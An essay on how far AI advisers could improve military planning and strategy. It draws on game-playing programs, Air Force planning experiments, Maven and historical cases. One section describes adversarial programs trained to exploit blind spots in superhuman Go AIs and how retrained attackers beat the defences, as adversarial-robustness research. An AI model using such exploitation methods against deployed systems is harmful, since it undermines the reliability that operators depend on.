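In January 2017 Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit poker against four leading professionals. It won by an average of 14.7 big blinds per hundred hands, the big blind being the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. Strong professionals usually win about five. Libratus made bets of up to twenty times the money already on the table, as the defence analyst Paul Scharre noted in *AI's Inhuman Advantage* (2023). Such "overbets" were not part of top-level play at the time, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), so in effect the experts had missed an option.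 The professionals found some situations that Libratus handled badly, but its developers had it work on those overnight.

General-purpose language models are much weaker at poker. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, March 2026) tested more than a dozen of them, without tools, over 5,000 hands each against a program that plays close to the perfect mixed strategy. All of them lost. GPT-4, released in 2023, lost 136 big blinds per hundred hands, about twice what it would have lost by folding every hand. The best model, GPT-5.3, lost 16. In 2022, the same program had beaten the 2018 computer poker champion by 19, so a model not built for poker did about as well against it as a specialist champion.

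That result probably makes the models look better than they are. A program that sticks to the safe mixture behaves like the attacker who takes route A one time in four, and it doesn't exploit opponents who choose among sound moves with the wrong frequencies. The models get those frequencies badly wrong. In one common situation, GPT-5.3 re-raised only with the strongest hands, so an attentive opponent could infer what it was holding. It also misread its own cards about 2% of the time. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* identifies a further flaw, a "knowing–doing gap", in which a model decides on one action and then takes another. An adviser could use a specialist program for poker, but no such program exists for most decisions in war.

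Stratego resembles war more closely. Each player secretly arranges forty pieces of different ranks, and the opponent learns what a piece is only when it fights. There are more than 10^33 possible arrangements. Google DeepMind's program DeepNash had reached the all-time top three on the largest online Stratego platform, but the best human players were still ahead of it (Google DeepMind, 2022).

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ataraxos, a Stratego program that cost a few thousand dollars to train. In twenty games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the most decorated player in the game's history, Ataraxos won fifteen, drew four and lost one. The match lasted three weeks, and Niemeijer could study the earlier games and change his approach. He also knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, which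 another former world champion considered a large handicap for the program. At that year's world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against people who came to try it.

This result counts against the critics because it suggests that the best human player had a lot of room to improve, even in a game that rewards unpredictability. Good Stratego requires bluffing and random choices, so strong players lose to weaker ones more often than in chess, and the margins between top players are tiny. Two perfect players would each score about 50%. Ataraxos scored 85%, counting draws as half, so roughly 35 percentage points came from mistakes that the best human player was still making after decades of practice.

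The evidence also supports Weisiger's claim about losing a significant share of the time, at least in faster games. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent for an online game in which two armies expand across a grid, each hidden from the other by a "fog of war". The agent topped the public rankings for ten weeks in a row, but it lost 67 of its 256 games against the player whom the community considers the best ever, and 18 of 50 against another leading player. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) report superhuman play in a version of chess with a similar fog.

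### StarCraft and Diplomacy

StarCraft II adds an economy and dozens of types of units that move in real time. In December 2018, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, 5–0 each. That version could see every visible part of the map at once. When DeepMind made it look through a moving camera, as people do, Komincz won the rematch. A 2019 version with a camera and limits on its speed ranked above 99.8% of players but was not superhuman.

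These wins are weaker evidence about advice than the poker and Stratego results. AI agents without speed limits are almost invincible in small-unit fighting because they can dodge enemy fire, and Scharre notes that even speed-limited agents seem to rely on their skill in such fights, perhaps at the expense of long-term planning. Fast control of units doesn't help an adviser to a general. Language models are much further behind in this game. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) still tests its agents against the game's built-in opponents at middling difficulty levels.

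Diplomacy is the closest of these games to statecraft. Seven players represent the European powers before the First World War. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves simultaneously, and nothing binds them to their promises. In 2022, Meta's program Cicero played forty games in an online league with five-minute turns. It averaged about 26% of the available score, where an equal share would be 14%, and finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. According to *Will machines make strategy?* in Engelsberg Ideas, Cicero combined a planning engine like those used for chess with a language model that wrote its messages, and its opponents apparently didn't know it was a machine. They therefore had no reason to look for a machine's weaknesses.

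In seven-player Diplomacy, nobody can guarantee a fair share by playing well, because the other six can combine against them. Brilliant play can even backfire if it makes a player look dangerous. A program also learns less from practising against copies of itself, because it has to predict human allies, who behave differently. This may be why Cicero reached the level of strong human players but didn't dominate as Ataraxos did.

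Since then, researchers have tested ordinary language models at Diplomacy, but mainly against one another. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) had each model play France twenty times against the same set of opponents. OpenAI's o3 did best, building large armies while staying on good terms with its neighbours. When the players could not send messages, it beat the runner-up, Kimi-K2, by 3.1 points. With negotiation allowed, its lead fell to 0.65, which could easily be chance. The study suggests that o3's agreements held it back. If so, an advantage in planning moves shrank once the players could talk. That matters for diplomacy, though these were 2025 models with no special training for the game.

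### Practice, and where a state could get it

Ataraxos and the Generals.io agent learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and becomes more likely to repeat whatever leads to a win. Barak and Edelman point out that this is harder when the reward comes late, because the program rarely reaches it. If every step carries a chance p of a fatal error, the probability of surviving H steps is (1 − p)^H. With a 5% chance of error, a learner would survive 100 steps only 0.6% of the time, so it would need about 170 attempts for each success. For a plan of 200 steps, it would need more than 28,000.

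In a game, each attempt takes almost no resources. Straka and colleagues built a simulator that can run nearly 43 million turns a second on one graphics processor, which is about eight months of play at the game's normal pace of two turns a second. Ataraxos played 163 million games against itself, according to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026).

Games also allow resets. A program can return to an earlier position and try something else, or start from one that makes learning easier. The Generals.io agent at first learned almost nothing on full-size maps because its random moves hardly ever reached the enemy's base. So the researchers started the two sides two to six squares apart, where accidental wins were common, and widened the gap in stages to at least seventeen. In the formula, this makes H small at first. With the same 5% chance of error per step, 36% of attempts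 get through twenty steps without one.

The third advantage is that a game has a clear winner. A war may have no agreed winner, and the running totals can mislead, as when American commanders in Vietnam measured progress by counting enemy dead. Running totals can mislead even in games. Liu, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*, compared pairs of positions in eight strategy games and found that the position with the higher current score led to the worse outcome in 8% to 68% of pairs, depending on the game. They call these pairs "scoreboard traps".

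A state can't fight the same war a million times, but it might practise in a simulator. Sokota and colleagues think their methods will work for many strategic problems that can be simulated quickly and accurately. Air combat is a good candidate because the physics of flight is well understood. In a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, an AI beat an experienced fighter pilot in simulated dogfights. It used head-on gunshots, which pilots aren't allowed to practise because the aircraft could collide. Collisions in a simulator kill nobody, so a tactic that works there may be too dangerous in a real aircraft.

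A simulator of a whole war would also have to predict how cabinets, soldiers and voters behave, and no one has reliable equations for that. A program that practises in a flawed simulator will learn to win by exploiting the flaws. Language models can stand in for these people, as they have in simulated nuclear crises, but the adviser then learns how language models react rather than how people do. The rules of a real war also keep changing. OpenAI's agents for the computer game Dota 2 won 99.4% of more than 7,000 online games, but engineers had to modify them whenever the game's developer added new characters or items.

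Human statesmen have the same difficulty. Bismarck had no practice wars before his first one, and relied on history, his experience as a diplomat and general good sense. An AI adviser could likewise bring skills learned in other fields. Those skills might help a lot. By the formula, if general competence reduces the chance of a fatal error from 5% to 1% per step, the share of 100-step plans that survive rises from 0.6% to 37%.

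So far, the evidence for such transfer is discouraging. Liu and colleagues showed leading language models pairs of positions from Freeciv, the game used in ForecastBench-Sim, and asked which would turn out better. On scoreboard traps, where the position with the higher current score turns out worse, the models were right only 26% to 34% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Telling them that the visible score could mislead raised this to between 32% and 38% for the leading models. On ordinary pairs, they scored 77% to 82%. About a quarter of Freeciv pairs are traps, so on a typical mix the models would be right roughly two-thirds of the time, while always picking the higher current score would be right about three-quarters of the time.

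The researchers then trained a small model on the results of saved games replayed to the end. It got 77.5% of the same traps right and kept much of its skill under rules it had never seen. When they trained it on a leading model's judgments instead, it stayed below chance. In this case, training on game results produced a skill that general ability had not.

A few games may be enough for some improvement. *SAGA* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that language-model agents in a similar game attend to urgent events and neglect investment in their cities. The paper's own agent, which carried lessons from one game to the next, scored higher in its fifth game than in its first on all four maps. But full-length games take language models a long time, and *CivBench* (2026) reports only 23 complete games of Civilization VI across four families of models, too few to rank them reliably. These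 studies also can't rule out that much stronger general models would transfer better.

### Hidden weaknesses

Weisiger expects a military AI to have blind spots that a motivated enemy could find. The best evidence for this comes from Go. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, is far better than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary program solely to beat it. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs could easily beat the adversary.

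The attacking program won by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones. More search time helped only partly, since the attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move. Human experts learned the trick and used it without a computer. The trick also worked on other superhuman Go programs that the attacker had never trained against.

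People can learn to avoid the trap quickly, so one might expect a superhuman program to do so too. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer had added examples of the trap to its training, and the improved program never lost to the original attacker. But Tseng and colleagues retrained the attacker, and it won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.
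- They put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. It learned to beat all the earlier attackers, but a new one won 81% of games after less than 5% as much training computation as the defender had used.
- They built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, and it fell for the ring as well.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that trains only against itself faces only opponents that play the way it does, so it may never encounter the positions it evaluates incorrectly.

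An enemy would find it harder to do this to a state's adviser. Wang and colleagues could query a copy of KataGo as often as they liked, whereas a government would try to keep its adviser secret, and a war offers few chances to experiment. But the trick also worked against other programs, which suggests that an enemy could practise on a similar system. If a state built its adviser on a publicly available model, its rivals would have something close to a copy. KataGo's developer could respond after the attacks became known, but in a campaign as short as that of 1940, a general staff may not have time to find out why its plans keep failing.

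### When both sides have advisers

The two-route game shows what changes when both governments have good advisers. Suppose that, without one, the defender guards B 70% of the time and the attacker takes A 60% of the time. A side with an adviser reads and exploits the habits of a side without one. If both have advisers, neither has habits to exploit. The attack then succeeds as follows:

| | Defender has no adviser | Defender has an adviser |
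|---|---|---|
| Attacker has no adviser | 56% | 36% |
| Attacker has an adviser | 62% | 50% |

If both sides acquire advisers, the attacker's chance of winning falls only from 56% to 50%. But an attacker who then gave up the adviser would have a 36% chance of winning, and a defender who did so would have a 62% chance of losing.

This assumes the advisers are equally good. The poker results suggest that one machine can outplay another by as much as machines outplay people. The program that Provost and colleagues used beat the 2018 computer champion by 19 big blinds per hundred hands, more than Libratus's margin over the professionals. A state with last year's adviser might therefore get little protection from it.

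It also assumes that each side keeps its decisions unpredictable. If both governments use the same commercial model and it recommends the same route every time, each can run the model to see what the other will be advised. An attacker who knew the defender's choice would win at least 60% of the time. The defender's adviser would need to use a secret random number to choose a route, and the leader would have to follow that choice even when it looked wrong.

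Giving both sides equally good advisers wouldn't necessarily restore the old balance, either. If both sides know about the route across the marsh, neither can surprise the other with it, but the attacker still wins 56% of the time, rather than the 50% that perfect play used to give. A newly discovered way of defending could shift the balance toward the defender.

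## Machine-made military plans compared with those of human staffs

No commander of a large force can keep track of everything that bears on a decision, so armies divide the work among a staff. One section tracks the enemy, another the supplies, another the air support. Each section keeps a running estimate, an up-to-date judgement of what its part of the situation means for the commander. For example, a count of 900 shells becomes an estimate when the supply officer works out that the guns can fire for two more days and the planned attack needs three. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) calls the running estimate the basic unit of staff work.

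In the US Army's seven-step planning process, the staff receives a mission, analyses it, and drafts several alternative plans, called courses of action. It plays each one out against the enemy's likely responses and compares the results. The commander chooses one, and the staff writes the orders.

Some military planning is a search within known limits. A staff with eight aircraft and eight targets can pair them in 40,320 ways, and if each aircraft has three possible routes, there are about 265 million combinations. Fuel, range, timing and munitions supply rule out most of them. A computer with accurate data on these limits can discard the impossible combinations and rank the rest, while a tired officer may settle for the first one that looks reasonable.

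Other steps have no such tables. If one plan takes a day and probably loses two aircraft, and another takes three days and loses none, the choice depends on how much the commander values the two days saved. The staff also relies heavily on inference in mission analysis, when it works out what the order requires and what it leaves unstated.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

In 2025, the US Air Force ran three two-week experiments in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. During each experiment, software teams built planning tools and tested them with air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from control screens. Each DASH covered one step in planning, and a larger experiment in 2026, MASH, combined the three steps.

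| Experiment | Task | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Listing possible actions towards a target or other object | Decisions seven times faster with the tools | Machine errors on a par with human errors |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choosing the best weapon for a target | Under 10 seconds, against about 16 minutes | Accuracy on a par with people |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Building courses of action | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes | Best tool 97% viable, people 48% |
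| MASH, May 2026 | All three in sequence | One crew did five or six tasks in the time of one | No scores reported |

In DASH 1, the same crews worked through one scenario unaided and then a similar one with the new tools, according to an official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025). The tools produced three times as many valid solutions, but the crews had also had some practice by then.

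The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that in DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 per problem, far more than a crew could read, so the ranking of the solutions mattered more than their number. Officials' accounts of the gain in speed differed widely. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the programme, put it at sixteenfold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Major General Robert Claude compared ten machine plans in eight seconds with three human plans in sixteen minutes, which Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated as 400 times faster per plan.

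Some of those plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gives the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor proposed for a day when cloud would interfere with the sensor. One company's tool gave valid recommendations about 70% of the time, though Ohlund said that a single fix would have raised this above 90%. Such subtle mistakes matter because people have to find them. Suppose a checker approves every sound plan but misses a third of the faulty ones. If 70% of the tool's plans are sound, one in eight approved plans will be faulty. If 97% are sound, about one in a hundred approved plans will be faulty.

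The 97% figure comes from DASH 3, in which six companies and an Air Force software team worked with American, Canadian and British operators. Some tasks were routine, such as planning an airstrike, and others were more obscure, such as protecting a disabled, drifting navy ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, but omits the other tools' scores, how many plans were judged and who judged them. Richards and Arrington explain that "viable" meant roughly that a plan could work given limits such as fuel and the forces available. A viable plan can still be a poor one, and the score doesn't measure how a plan would fare against an enemy who reacts.

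Ohlund gave several caveats about the comparison in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The best tool came from one company, which the Air Force did not name. Before the test, its developers had standardised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written material for the software. The operators received the same briefing of about twenty pages, but most had trained for air operations, and they had an hour to solve problems that also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training. The organisers deliberately put them under pressure, and the operators often forgot or misremembered what they had read.

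Human staffs do forget things under stress, so the test was fair in that respect. But the 48% is a poor guide to how much room there is to improve on human planning, because a practised joint staff with a day to work might do much better.

Observers noticed no hallucinations (plausible but false AI output) in DASH 3, and one lieutenant described some of the plans as "about 80% solutions". The simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers added its effects by hand, which made DASH 3 a weak test of whether the tools still made mistakes like the one about cloud. Ohlund also said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for use, and that generating courses of action is one of thirteen steps towards a plan that forces can carry out. If each step independently had a 97% chance of success, all thirteen would succeed only 67% of the time.

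MASH tested whether tools from different companies could pass work to one another. One captain said that a task had taken the team nearly an hour a week earlier, and that they could now do five or six in that time (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). That is one crew's impression after a week of practice, and Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was still under way (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*). A later DASH moved on to ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley) reports no scores for it, although they would be more relevant to strategy.

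### Other comparisons

*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes an experiment in mission analysis at the US Army's Command and General Staff College. Fourteen students prepared a briefing by the usual methods in about five hours, while two students using AI agents took two hours. That is about 70 person-hours compared with four. The AI briefing reached "60% equivalence" to the human one, or 90% excluding the slides that needed maps and diagrams, which the agents could not draw. It had a clearer mission statement but lacked some elements, such as risk assessments, because the agents' instructions had gaps.

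The saving in labour is impressive, but the scale is a poor measure of quality. A score of 100% meant an exact match with the students' briefing, so an AI that improved on the briefing would lose marks. The article doesn't say who did the scoring. The agents also ran on models equivalent to GPT-4.1, which is far behind the best models of late 2026.

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) uses a better measure, a list by military planners of 1,257 things that a good mission analysis should contain or avoid. Twenty language models wrote briefs on ten fictional crises, each described in ten to twelve incomplete and sometimes contradictory documents, and another model graded the briefs against the list. The best model got 62% right. Across the main group of sixteen models, the briefs included 58% of the required points that a document stated outright, but only 33% of those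 that the models had to infer.

In one crisis scenario, an American president has declared a no-fly zone over the coast of Cuba to protect civilians and has also asked for reserve plans for regime change. A good staff would keep the two visibly separate so that the no-fly zone doesn't look like a pretext for invasion. The models were particularly weak at anticipating what the commander would need to know (31%) and which decisions lay ahead (38%). They scored only 41% on forces and resources, a task that might seem suited to a machine. Most of their failures were omissions, which a busy commander may not notice.

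Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues graded no human briefs, so nobody knows whether a human staff would score 50% or 90% on the same list. The planners who checked the grading agreed with one another only moderately. Each model also had to write its brief of at most 3,000 words from a single prompt, and a system that checked and revised its own work might do better.

There is less published evidence from China. A Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post describes a system in Xi'an built on the Chinese model DeepSeek. Its developers said it assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this. The human planners would have about 17 seconds per scenario, which is enough for a quick score but not for a plan, so the comparison seems to be about sorting many variants quickly.

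### Maven and Agent Network

Palantir, an American data company, builds the Maven Smart System for both NATO and the United States. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the American version. The system combines drone video, satellite images, radar and written reports on one map. Image-recognition models mark possible targets for people to check. For each target, the software lists the aircraft or weapons that could strike it and compares them by time, distance and fuel. A user can then order the strike and watch the result, as American forces did on a large scale in the 2026 war with Iran.

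Much of Maven's value comes from gathering data before planning starts. Drew Cukor, the founding director of the American project, said that staff used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If so, software that did all the gathering would give the same people about thirty times as much time for analysis. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about twenty people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff in the Iraq war of 2003. The earlier cell worked in a real war with older communications, so not all of the difference is due to the software.

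Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026, is a set of AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The U.S. Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says the system does not select or strike targets by itself. The announcement gives no figures for how good the options are.

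These systems may also let headquarters shrink. Richards and Arrington point out that a smaller staff can disperse more easily and gives off fewer signals for an enemy to detect. But a staff with no spare people may collapse when it loses a section chief or its network connection.

### When a faster decision wins

John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who became a military theorist, described combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting (working out what the observations mean), deciding and acting. Each action changes the situation the opponent has to observe, so the side with the shorter cycle can act again while the other is still responding to the previous move.

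Suppose a missile launcher fires and later drives off to hide, and the nearest aircraft is 15 minutes away. If planning takes 19 minutes, as it did for people in DASH 3, the aircraft arrives 34 minutes after the launch. If planning takes one minute, it arrives after 16. Faster planning therefore changes the result only if the launcher leaves between 16 and 34 minutes after firing.

For larger forces, movement usually takes much longer than planning. Suppose a division's staff needs 20 hours to write a plan and the division then needs 72 hours to reach the battlefield, for a total of 92 hours. An AI adviser that cut planning to one hour would make planning twenty times faster but reduce the total by only about a fifth, to 73 hours. Cutting planning to a few seconds, as the US Army hopes to do with its experimental planner COA-GPT, would save only about one more hour.

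The gain may be even smaller than 19 hours, because a good staff sends out an early warning before the plan is finished, so that units can pack and set off in roughly the right direction. If the division can leave after two hours while the slow staff is still at work, it arrives after 74 hours, only one hour later than with the fast staff.

Fast planning is more useful once something goes wrong. If a bridge on the route collapses 40 hours into the march, the slow staff has a new plan at hour 60 and the fast one at hour 41. The fast staff can also wait up to 19 hours before deciding, collect newer information about the enemy, and still have the division in place when the slow staff would. Its plan then depends on a shorter forecast. But the units below have to plan their own parts too, and a battalion that needs four hours for this can't use a new order every hour.

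Writing the order is also only part of planning. A brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used AI throughout its planning in a training exercise, according to an account published by the Modern War Institute. A tool turned a transcript of the staff's discussion into a draft order in thirty minutes. Each complete order still took about 23 hours, so an instant draft would have saved only another half-hour.

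The pace of a whole war often depends on ships and diplomacy. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands on 2 April 1982, the main British warships began leaving port three days later, and British troops landed on 21 May. For much of April, the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, flew between the capitals looking for a settlement. No planning tool would have moved the ships or the two governments much faster. But the British had loaded their ships in such a hurry that they had to rearrange stores at Ascension Island on the way. With a planner that could work out the right loading order in an hour, the ships could have sailed on the same day with their cargo in the right place.

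### From tactical problems to strategy

In DASH 3, the organisers supplied the commander's intent and tables that gave each weapon's chance of defeating each kind of target, and the tools had to find combinations that fitted. Success at this task is good evidence that machines can take over a large part of tactical staff work, at least once someone has prepared the data.

Campaigns are harder to put into tables because their parts affect one another. Hochfellner (2026), in *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, gives the example of a commander who reinforces one line of effort, which may succeed locally while another runs out of strength too soon. Waiting preserves the force but gives up the initiative. An optimiser could weigh these effects if it knew their size, but that depends partly on what the enemy does next.

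Strategy involves judging the aim itself, because a plan could be 100% viable and still serve a policy that fails. A tool like those in DASH could work out how to keep fighters over Cuba around the clock, including the tankers and the timetable. But the models in *MA-Bench* did worst on the kind of question that policy depends on, such as whether the no-fly zone will protect anyone and whether preparing for regime change will undermine the case for the zone.

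Better tactical planning can still improve strategy by showing leaders what is possible. Suppose a president wants to consider ten responses to a crisis, but the staff has time to work out only three. The staff drops the other seven, perhaps because they are unfamiliar rather than bad. An adviser that could check all ten overnight might find that four are impossible with the ships available and that one of the neglected responses needs half the force. The president could then choose among six workable responses instead of at most three, though the check would not show which of them would make the other government give way.

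## Whether leaders would follow better advice, and whether they could recognise it

By one count, Joseph Stalin received and dismissed 87 separate warnings in 1940 and 1941 that Germany would invade the Soviet Union. When the invasion began on 22 June 1941, the Luftwaffe wrecked the Soviet air force on the ground, and German armies broke through the troops Stalin had placed along the border and surrounded hundreds of thousands of them. In *What Stalin Knew*, a review of retired CIA officer David Murphy's book on the warnings, Steury (2006) concludes that the intelligence services did their job and that Stalin alone was to blame for ignoring the warnings.

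Stalin had reasons to doubt the warnings of a German invasion. He was sure that Hitler would finish the war with Britain before starting another. Murphy reprints two letters from Hitler, which may not be genuine, saying that German troops were moving east to escape British bombing. Churchill and Roosevelt also warned Stalin, but he had no particular reason to trust either. The historian Kirill Anderson, in *Stalin ignores warnings of invasion*, calls the information Stalin received very contradictory. A week before the attack, an agent gave the date as 21 or 22 June, and Stalin wrote on the report that the agent was a disinformer.

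More warnings do little to persuade someone who suspects a plot. Suppose Stalin put the chance of a German attack that summer at 5%, and thought that if no attack was coming, there was a 50% chance that Britain would flood him with false warnings. A flood of warnings would then be at most twice as likely if an attack was coming than if it wasn't, so it should have raised his estimate only to about 10%. Even eighty-seven warnings would count for little more than one if they might all come from the same plot. Stalin needed evidence that a plotter could not have faked, and a better adviser might have told him what to look for.

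Stalin's human advisers had learned what he wanted to hear. Ivan Proskurov, the head of military intelligence, told him the truth anyway. Stalin dismissed him in July 1940, and the regime shot him in October 1941. His successor, Filipp Golikov, suppressed or altered reports that contradicted Stalin's beliefs. According to HistoryNet, Golikov dismissed warnings of an invasion as British or German disinformation, and his career prospered. An AI adviser has no career to protect, but the officials who run it do, and a leader who dislikes its answers can have it replaced with a different model.

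Hitler had poor intelligence on Soviet tank strength when he invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, but better intelligence might not have changed his mind. In 1942 he told the Finnish military leader Carl Gustav Mannerheim that if anyone had said a country could start a war with 35,000 tanks, he would have called them crazy. He said that knowing about the tanks would have made the decision harder, but that he would have invaded anyway.

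### How long a track record has to be

A brilliant plan and a reckless one can look alike beforehand. A leader who can't tell them apart could instead check how often the adviser has been right.

Imagine two kinds of adviser. A good one picks the better of two courses 60% of the time, and a useless one does no better than a coin toss. The leader doesn't know which kind this adviser is and starts by giving each an even chance. Every right call multiplies the odds that the adviser is good by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. Every wrong call multiplies them by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. The leader's confidence then grows slowly:

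| Decisions so far | Right calls | Chance that the adviser is good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 55% |
| 10 | 6 | 55% |
| 50 | 30 | 73% |
| 100 | 60 | 88% |
| 150 | 90 | 95% |

One successful war is therefore very weak evidence. A leader would need about 150 comparable decisions to be reasonably sure, and no leader fights that many comparable wars. The example also understates the difficulty, because it assumes that the leader finds out whether each decision was right. In practice, a leader sees what followed from the chosen course but not what would have followed from the rejected one. Developers also replace their models every few months, so any long record would partly reflect the performance of older models.

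A much better adviser would stand out sooner. Leaders would typically need only about eight decisions to distinguish an adviser that was right 90% of the time from a coin toss. If AI advice is as powerful as Amodei expects, they should notice quickly. But if chance and capable enemies keep the success rate of even the best plans close to 60%, a perfect adviser could serve for a generation without anyone being sure that its record wasn't luck.

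Forecasts offer a quicker test, since an adviser can make hundreds that resolve within weeks. AI systems already match the best human forecasters on such questions. A good score would show that the adviser understands current events, but it would be weaker evidence that its plans would work, because those depend on what would happen if the leader did something new.

### Whether leaders can check the plan itself

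Barak and Edelman think that people can often judge an answer they could not have found. In their thought experiment, a human chief executive judges an AI adviser's suggestions in this way. They appeal to the computer science principle that checking a solution is easier than finding it. It takes some searching to find two prime numbers that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Similarly, undergraduates now learn quantum mechanics in a few terms, although physicists needed several scientific revolutions to discover it.

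But Barak and Edelman also say that nobody can assess a long-term strategy with confidence until someone has carried it out. A company's directors can't test a ten-year strategy in advance the way engineers can test the design of a bridge. Even afterwards, people may disagree about whether the strategy was good. Barak and Edelman give the example of Jack Welch, who ran General Electric for two decades and whose record people still dispute.

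Only some parts of a military plan are easy to check. A staff can calculate whether the ships will hold the tanks and whether the fuel will last, and the planning tools in the Air Force's DASH experiments did well on problems of this kind. But a staff can't calculate whether the enemy's allies will stay out of the war.

Some errors are obvious to a person who knows one more fact. In *Contextual Judgement in the Age of AI*, Turekian, Gabel and Martin (2026) imagine a student who uses AI to evaluate a vaccination strategy. The analysis is clear and thorough but wrong, because it overlooks unreliable refrigeration, power cuts and public distrust. A nurse in the district could have spotted the problem quickly. A leader is therefore more likely to catch such errors by showing a plan to people who know the local conditions. But secrecy limits how many of them can see it, and they can't help if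 only the enemy knows the missing fact.

A staff can also test a plan by inventing enemy responses and asking the adviser how it would answer each one. If one response in ten would defeat the plan, a staff that tries twenty at random has an 88% chance of finding at least one that would. If only one in a hundred would, the chance is 18%, and the enemy will be looking for that response. Machines can help by trying 300 responses, which raises the chance to 95%. But a machine built on the same model as the adviser may miss the same responses the adviser does. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, call this loss of variety "algorithmic monoculture".

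Advice is best tested by using it, but the test may come too late. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) describes how the computer scientist David Parnas resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising on an automated American defence against nuclear missiles. Parnas argued that nobody could test the software realistically before a war, because it relied on assumptions about the enemy's missiles and decoys, which the enemy could change on the day. Military software usually becomes reliable through repairs in the field, and programmers have flown out to navy ships by helicopter to make them. A missile attack lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs. Most campaigns last longer, so a leader can try a plan in stages if the first step can be reversed.

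There may also be good plans that no one can explain. Barak and Edelman consider an AI with superhuman intuition, whose decisions simply turn out well. In 2022 they could not rule this out, but they saw no evidence for it in the successes of deep learning. They note that chess experts who are baffled by one of AlphaZero's moves often understand it by the end of the game. A president would have to approve a similarly baffling plan before seeing how it turned out.

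### Whether the human partner keeps adding anything

In 2005, two American amateurs with ordinary computers won an online chess tournament in which players could consult computers, beating teams that included grandmasters. The amateurs were good at running several engines and deciding which one to believe. Human help was useful at the time, and skill at using the engines could matter more than skill at chess.

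As chess engines improved, the human contribution to mixed teams seems to have faded. Correspondence chess is better evidence of this than the disappearance of big mixed-team tournaments, which shows only what players expect. Correspondence players are allowed to consult engines for days over a single move, and nearly all top-level games now end in draws, so there is little sign that the people still make a difference.

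The more accurate an adviser is, the harder it is for a leader to improve on its advice by overruling it. If an adviser chooses correctly between two options 80% of the time, 100 recommendations include 80 good ones and 20 bad ones. A leader who wrongly overrules a tenth of the good ones loses eight right decisions, and has to overrule more than eight of the 20 bad ones to end up with more right decisions overall. In general, a leader who isn't over four times as likely to overrule bad advice as good advice would do better to accept every recommendation. With an adviser that is right 95% of the time, the threshold rises to 19 times.

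Chess is an imperfect comparison for war, because a chess engine has complete information about the board and a fixed aim, checkmate. A president may know something that is missing from the AI adviser's data, such as what another leader said in private, and can also change the aim.

### Cheap prediction and the value of judgement

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay think that the need to choose aims will make people more important in war. According to Georgia Tech, where Lindsay teaches, they divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) argues that machine learning makes prediction easier and so raises the value of the good data and clear judgement that must go with it. They add that armies may not have enough of either in war, and expect those that rely on AI to face uncertainty, friction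 and constant controversy.

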